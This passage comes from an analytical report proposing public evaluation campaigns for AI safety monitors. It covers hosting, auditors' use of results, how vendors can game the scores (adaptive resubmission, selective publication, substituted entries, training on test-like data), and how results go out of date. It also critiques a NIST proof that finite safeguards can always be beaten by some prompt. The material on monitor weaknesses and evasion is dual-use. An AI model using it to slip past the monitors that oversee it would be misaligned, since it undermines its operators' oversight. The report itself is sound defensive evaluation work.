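MLCommons already maintains hidden prompts for its chatbot benchmark, so it would mainly have to add harmless traffic and a cost function. As an industry consortium, it would also have to keep members who sell monitors away from the test data. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Such a body could obtain real traffic more easily than anyone else, but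 it would have a worse conflict of interest than MLCommons because its founders would be grading themselves and their competitors.

Two hosts would be safer than one. NIST could run the main test on AITE, while the British institute ran the same containers on its own harmless conversations and held the weapons partitions. If the two false-alarm rates differed greatly, the cause would probably be a difference between the two sets of conversations. Participants would also agree beforehand to let either host publish all results 60 days after scoring, so neither government could quietly withhold them.

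### Who would use the results

The first users would be vendors and researchers, as in speaker recognition. Operators choosing a monitor would come next, and they need results that name the product. The plan therefore has two kinds of entry. Research entries can stay anonymous, which keeps the protection for risky ideas that NIST values. Product entries are listed by name and version number, and each result applies only to that version. Vendors could cite their error rates, but if NIST is a host, its ban on advertising that implies endorsement would also apply, because the ban comes from a federal regulation that NIST couldn't waive for one evaluation.

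Outside auditors are a newer group of possible users. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to voluntary safety measures, including independent audits (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). They have since promised to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

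These auditors will need a standard to measure against. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors' access is also uncertain. OpenAI's chief executive promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot program appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

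A common test would let an auditor start from error rates that the audited company hadn't produced. Suppose a company estimates that 1 in 50,000 of its conversations is harmful and considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Its β is again about 100, so the auditor can read the normalized cost from the middle column, then ask for the false-alarm rate on the company's own traffic. An internal standard could take the same form, for example a normalized cost below 0.5 at the company's declared β.

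This works only if the company enters the monitor it actually uses. Anthropic's system reads Claude's activations, so it couldn't enter the main test, and the open-weight chatbot in the tandem track wouldn't suit it either. The host would have to let the auditor take some of the hidden trials to Anthropic and run them there. As in the remote track, those trials couldn't be reused afterward. Measuring a 0.1% false-alarm rate would use up 30,000 harmless conversations for a single company.

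## How such tests are gamed and how they go out of date

If auditors and customers rely on a campaign's results, vendors have a reason to raise their scores in ways that don't improve their monitors. Some of these break the rules, but others are ordinary habits, such as trying many versions and keeping the best. Even results obtained honestly become less useful as users, policies and attacks change.

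### Repeated submissions

A team that can submit many times can learn about the hidden labels from its scores alone. Suppose a test has 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, and a leaderboard shows each submission's accuracy. A team submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set is about 50% accurate, but luck moves its score up or down by 0.4 percentage points on average. The team reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which raises the average accuracy of the 100 sets to 50.4%. Then it takes the majority answer for each conversation.

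The right answer gets 50.4 votes on average and the wrong one 49.6, a lead of 0.8. This lead has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the majority is right with probability $\Phi(0.8/10) = 53.2\%$. As long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$, the gain is about

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The same method would be right 50% of the time on new conversations, so the extra 3.2 points come entirely from overfitting. A team that kept only the highest-scoring of its 100 random submissions would gain about 1.25 points. With 2,500 submissions, voting gains about 15.5 points, compared with 1.7 for keeping the highest-scoring one.

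*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proves that a similar attack can raise a score by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ on an ordinary leaderboard, such as the one used by the contest company Kaggle, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of test examples. Keeping the test data secret doesn't stop the attack, because a submitted program can compute a fixed, random-looking answer from the text of each conversation. Limiting submissions helps. At TrojAI's rate of one every 12 hours, 100 submissions would take 50 days.

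Blum and Hardt's remedy is the Ladder, a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. It also rounds scores to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of one point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however often the team submits. That leaves few possible score histories, so a standard statistical bound can cover all of them at once.

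The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the displayed score is close to the true score of the team's best submission so far. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error is at most of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however the team chose its submissions. Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.11 for 100 submissions and 10,000 items, no better than $\sqrt{k/n} = 0.10$. For 10,000 submissions it is 0.12, while $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 1, so the guarantee is mainly useful when teams submit very often. In practice the Ladder did better than its worst case. It resisted the attack in a simulation, and on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard.

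The Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission. It is also weaker if one team opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which lets researchers use a hidden dataset to check the answers to many different questions. For each question, a program called Thresholdout compares the answer from the training data with the answer from the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training answer, so the researcher learns only that they agree. If they don't, it returns the hidden answer with some random noise added and counts the disagreement toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops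 answering.

Until Thresholdout reaches its limit on questions that reveal overfitting, every answer it gives is, with high probability, within a chosen distance of the truth. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 hidden items whose features were pure noise. Selecting 500 features with an ordinary hidden set gave a reported accuracy above 63%, when the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this, although its reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points.

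Both methods restrict which questions they answer because, as *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports, a method that efficiently answers arbitrary questions needs an amount of data that grows with roughly the square root of the number of questions.

Neither guarantee is precise enough for measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate. Thresholdout's theorem requires more than $1/0.0005^2$, or 4 million, hidden conversations to keep every answer within 0.05 percentage points of the truth. An organizer would do better to allow few submissions and rank teams on a final set for which they have received no feedback.

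In ordinary contests, overfitting of this kind is usually small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Where the top submissions did overfit, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had tiny test sets or had not split the data at random. One of them split brain recordings from seven people by person, and a test of monitors that split its attacks by author could have the same problem. But Kaggle chooses winners by their final scores, so a team gains nothing by inflating its public score. The result is therefore good evidence for splitting a test into public and final sets, but weaker evidence about leaderboards where teams compete on the public score.

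Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to study the effect of choosing settings directly on the test data. With 30 settings available, scores rose slightly, and rankings barely changed if everyone tuned this way. Rankings are unfair if only some teams do so, and the paper cites a case where one deliberately tuned model reached the top ranks of a leaderboard. Monitors may also be more prone to overfitting through test reuse than many other classifiers, because their task usually has only two possible labels. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), such overfitting is much harder when a task has many.

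### Publishing only the best result

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could test many unreleased versions of a model there and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the public model then took second place. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.)

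To measure the gain from entering several versions of a model, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

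LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It adds that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024. It also says the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error.

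The 11-point gain is plausible for versions of equal quality. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 equal models would be about 14 points above their average by chance. If the versions differ in quality, the gain can be larger, but part of it is then real, because the company has found a model that voters prefer. LMArena is also right that the identical copies differed only by chance, but a company that publishes only the higher of two such scores still benefits from that chance.

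LMArena had also said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, replied that this doesn't address the main problem, which is that companies can choose which version to release after seeing the scores. Readers also never learn how the other 26 versions scored.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. In a campaign with fixed trials, unlike in the Arena, identical monitors get identical scores, so a vendor gains nothing by entering copies. It would still gain by entering many slightly different monitors. In the example plan, each vendor should therefore name its main product entry before scoring and not be allowed to withdraw it. NIST's custom of anonymous results should be limited in the same way, or vendors would reveal their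 names only after doing well.

### Entries that nobody would run

Speaker recognition teams improved their scores by combining many systems into one, which was legitimate but of little use to anyone running a system. Gonzalez-Rodriguez describes a 2002 workshop where a standard system that analyzed the sound of a voice had an equal error rate of 0.7%. A combination of systems that used rhythm, pronunciation, word choice and other habits had the same error rate, and adding the standard system to that combination lowered it to 0.2%.

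To get these gains, teams formed large consortia and submitted fusions of up to tens of systems, which he calls "valid but unrealistic". Teams also learned from each other's papers, so many entries differed only in small details. New ideas could rarely match or improve a mature system at first, so teams that wanted a good rank had little reason to try them.

Conformity would be worse for monitors than for speaker recognition, because similar monitors probably have similar blind spots. An attacker who gets past one product could get past several. The plan's speed limits rule out the largest fusions, and the host could also rank single models separately. To reward new ideas, the host could publish how much each entry improves the winner when the two are combined. Suppose the winner misses 5% of harmful conversations and a low-ranked newcomer catches half of those. Combining them could cut the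 miss rate to 2.5%, so the newcomer deserves attention if it adds few false alarms.

### Tuned, substituted and coached entries

A team that knows the operating point can build a monitor that works only there. The plan's three values of β make this harder. The host could also draw a fourth value at random after submissions close, so that tuning only to the announced values would lower a team's rank.

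A company can also enter a different system from the one it offers the public. After the release of Llama 4, LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta's entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena added the public version to its site and tightened its policy. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as the two versions of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers show.

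For monitors, the host can keep the tested container and record its digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file. The host can also buy the product through an ordinary customer account, run 1,000 development conversations through it and compare its verdicts with the entry's. This check is especially important in the remote track, where a vendor could recognize the host's account and send that account's traffic to a more expensive model.

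The remaining way to game a test is to train on it, and some vendors may obtain real test items. A company that runs its own model on Chatbot Arena receives every prompt that users send to that model, and the share of prompts that Cohere collected rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena disputes how the paper presented open models and puts their share at 40.9%. That is close to the paper's combined figure of 38.6% for open-weight and fully open-source models, so the disagreement is mostly about which models count as open.

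Training on imitations of test items can raise a score almost as much as training on the items themselves. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts in the style of the Arena. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge and is not the Arena. This is fair, but the experiment still shows that training on data in a test's style can more than double a score without much general improvement.

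Vendors should train on realistic attacks, so no rule can forbid them from imitating the test's attacks. The host can make imitation less useful by hiring different writers for each round and removing stylistic clues, like the silences in ASVspoof's recordings. To detect leaks, it can compare each monitor's miss rates on older hidden attacks and new ones of the same kind. If one monitor does much better on the old attacks and the others don't, it has probably been exposed to them.

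### How results go out of date

A test can become too easy. If monitors improve until they miss 1% of harmful conversations, each of the plan's 600-conversation harmful partitions will yield only six errors, and the test can't separate a monitor that misses 1% from one that misses 1.5%. The host could collect 3,000 conversations per partition instead, but harder conversations would usually be more informative. NIST made its speaker tests harder. Gonzalez-Rodriguez lists interviews recorded through several microphones in 2008, unusually loud and quiet speech in 2010, and added noise in 2012.

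Test results also go out of date when traffic changes. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and then a new feature brings in conversations on which the rate is 2%. If these make up 5% of traffic, the overall rate nearly doubles, to 0.195%. At β = 100, this adds almost 0.1 to the cost, although the monitor is unchanged.

Policy changes make some old labels wrong. If a new policy forbids something that appears in 0.1% of the plan's 300,000 harmless conversations, a monitor that applies it perfectly will get 300 false alarms under the old labels. The host should store the policy version and the annotators' reasons with each label so it can find and relabel the affected conversations.

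A new kind of product may need a new test. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of messages rarely interrupts a chatbot conversation, so testing it on chatbots would not reveal that it could often interrupt an agent. If it has the same error rate on an agent's actions, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt 39% of harmless sessions with 500 actions.

### NIST's proof about finite safeguards

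Attackers who adapt to a defense have defeated many defenses that pass tests with fixed attacks. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it says explains why this will continue. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev treats a set of safeguards as a checker, a program that confirms a true statement if it receives a proof it can verify. The main theorem allows prompts of any length. A policy then forbids infinitely many of them, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. For any number $n$, the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than $n$ bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer and each outputs at most one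 prompt.

Suppose the checker could confirm, for some forbidden prompt, that no program shorter than $n$ bits outputs it. A short program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs and output the first prompt confirmed. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program only has to store $n$, which takes about 20 bits if $n$ is a million. For a large enough $n$, the program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program this short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for such an $n$, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

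A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. It assumes that programs for producing all such prompts are available. If $n$ is so large that every forbidden prompt has a program of at most $n$ bits that outputs it, the statement is false for all of them, and the theorem holds only trivially, because the checker doesn't confirm false statements.

NIST concludes from this that any finite collection of safeguards can be beaten by some adversarial prompt, but the argument doesn't show that. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, and a monitor can block the prompt without confirming it. A monitor that blocks every prompt, for example, follows a single rule and lets nothing through. Nobody would use such a monitor, but the proof doesn't account for false alarms, so it doesn't show that a useful monitor must fail.

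The proof also doesn't give a miss rate, compare one monitor with another, or estimate how long an attacker would have to search, all of which a campaign tries to find out. Vassilev points out that it doesn't show how to find prompts that work. NIST's announcement recommends continuing to look for new attacks, updating the safeguards, and preparing to limit the damage when a safeguard fails, which is sound advice with or without the theorem. Vassilev describes the goal as making new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The plan's attack track measures part of that requirement by counting attempts.

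### Attack categories change as well

A campaign also needs a list of attack types, and these lists go out of date quickly. NIST published an edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI in 2025 and released a draft of the next on November 9, 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a separate index for them alongside the general one. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Comments are open until December 18, so the categories may still change.

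If an organizer had based its partitions only on attacks against chatbots, it would now need to add partitions for agents. Changing the partitions also changes the average cost, even if every monitor performs as before. The organizer should therefore label each attack with its category and the edition of the taxonomy. When a new edition appears, the organizer can reclassify the old attacks and recompute earlier results, so that a change of categories isn't mistaken for progress. An earlier round will still have no results for any category in which it had no attacks.

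### Ways to keep a test current

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New data each round | Leaks, overfitting, old attacks and old traffic | Scores from different rounds are hard to compare |
| Publishing retired data | Wrong labels and a shortage of training data | Attackers can read it, and researchers may keep testing on it |
| Surprise conditions | Tuning to a familiar test | The result depends partly on how fast the team works |
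| Expiry dates | Old scores in advertising and audits | The right period is partly a guess |
| Retesting old systems | Telling progress from a change in difficulty | The host needs working copies |

New data is the most effective remedy, and the others mostly make up for its drawbacks. It is expensive, so the host may be tempted to replace only part of the test. The host can reasonably keep a quarter of the hidden trials for one more round if teams have received no detailed feedback on them, and these repeated trials allow a direct comparison between the rounds.

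The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each one for validation after its round. NIST did something similar with speech in 2012, when it let teams build their models of target speakers from recordings used in earlier evaluations. A retired set must be clearly marked, or people may keep using it for as long as they used the KDD Cup data. In tests of monitors, the host could give old attacks only to registered teams and withhold the weapons partitions entirely.

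In NIST's keyword-search evaluations, which began in 2013, systems had to find spoken words in a surprise language that NIST did not disclose until the evaluation started, such as Vietnamese in 2013 and Tamil in 2014. Teams had limited time to build a system for it, so they had to develop methods that worked for many languages. A campaign for monitors could reveal a seventh harm policy two weeks before the deadline. Operators often change their rules, so it would be useful to know which monitors can follow a new policy without months of retraining. The host should report this result separately, because a small vendor might have an excellent monitor but too few staff to adapt it in two weeks.

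Expiry dates are less common, but LMArena's reply to Singh and colleagues describes a related policy. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena will mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. For monitors, a result could expire after 12 months, or earlier if the product or the policy changes. The host could also run a small check between rounds. If a monitor missed 5% of 600 attacks in the main test and now misses 10% of new ones, a check with 300 new attacks would find a statistically significant difference nearly 80% of the time.

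A host that keeps the containers can easily retest old systems to see whether the attacks have become harder. Suppose last year's best monitor missed 5% of last year's attacks and this year's best misses 4% of this year's. If the old monitor misses 9% of this year's attacks, the attacks have become harder and the new monitor misses fewer than half as many as the old one. Without the old container, the host would see only the drop from 5% to 4% and could mistake it for slow progress. Chatbot Arena has had this problem on a large scale. Singh and colleagues found that it had effectively retired 205 of 243 public models without notice, while its official list named only 47. Its rating method compares models that were never paired through opponents they have in common, and removing so many models weakens those comparisons. A campaign should therefore require entrants to let it rerun their containers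 for several years. Vendors of remote monitors can change or shut down the model at any time, which rules out dependable reruns, so results for those monitors should expire sooner.
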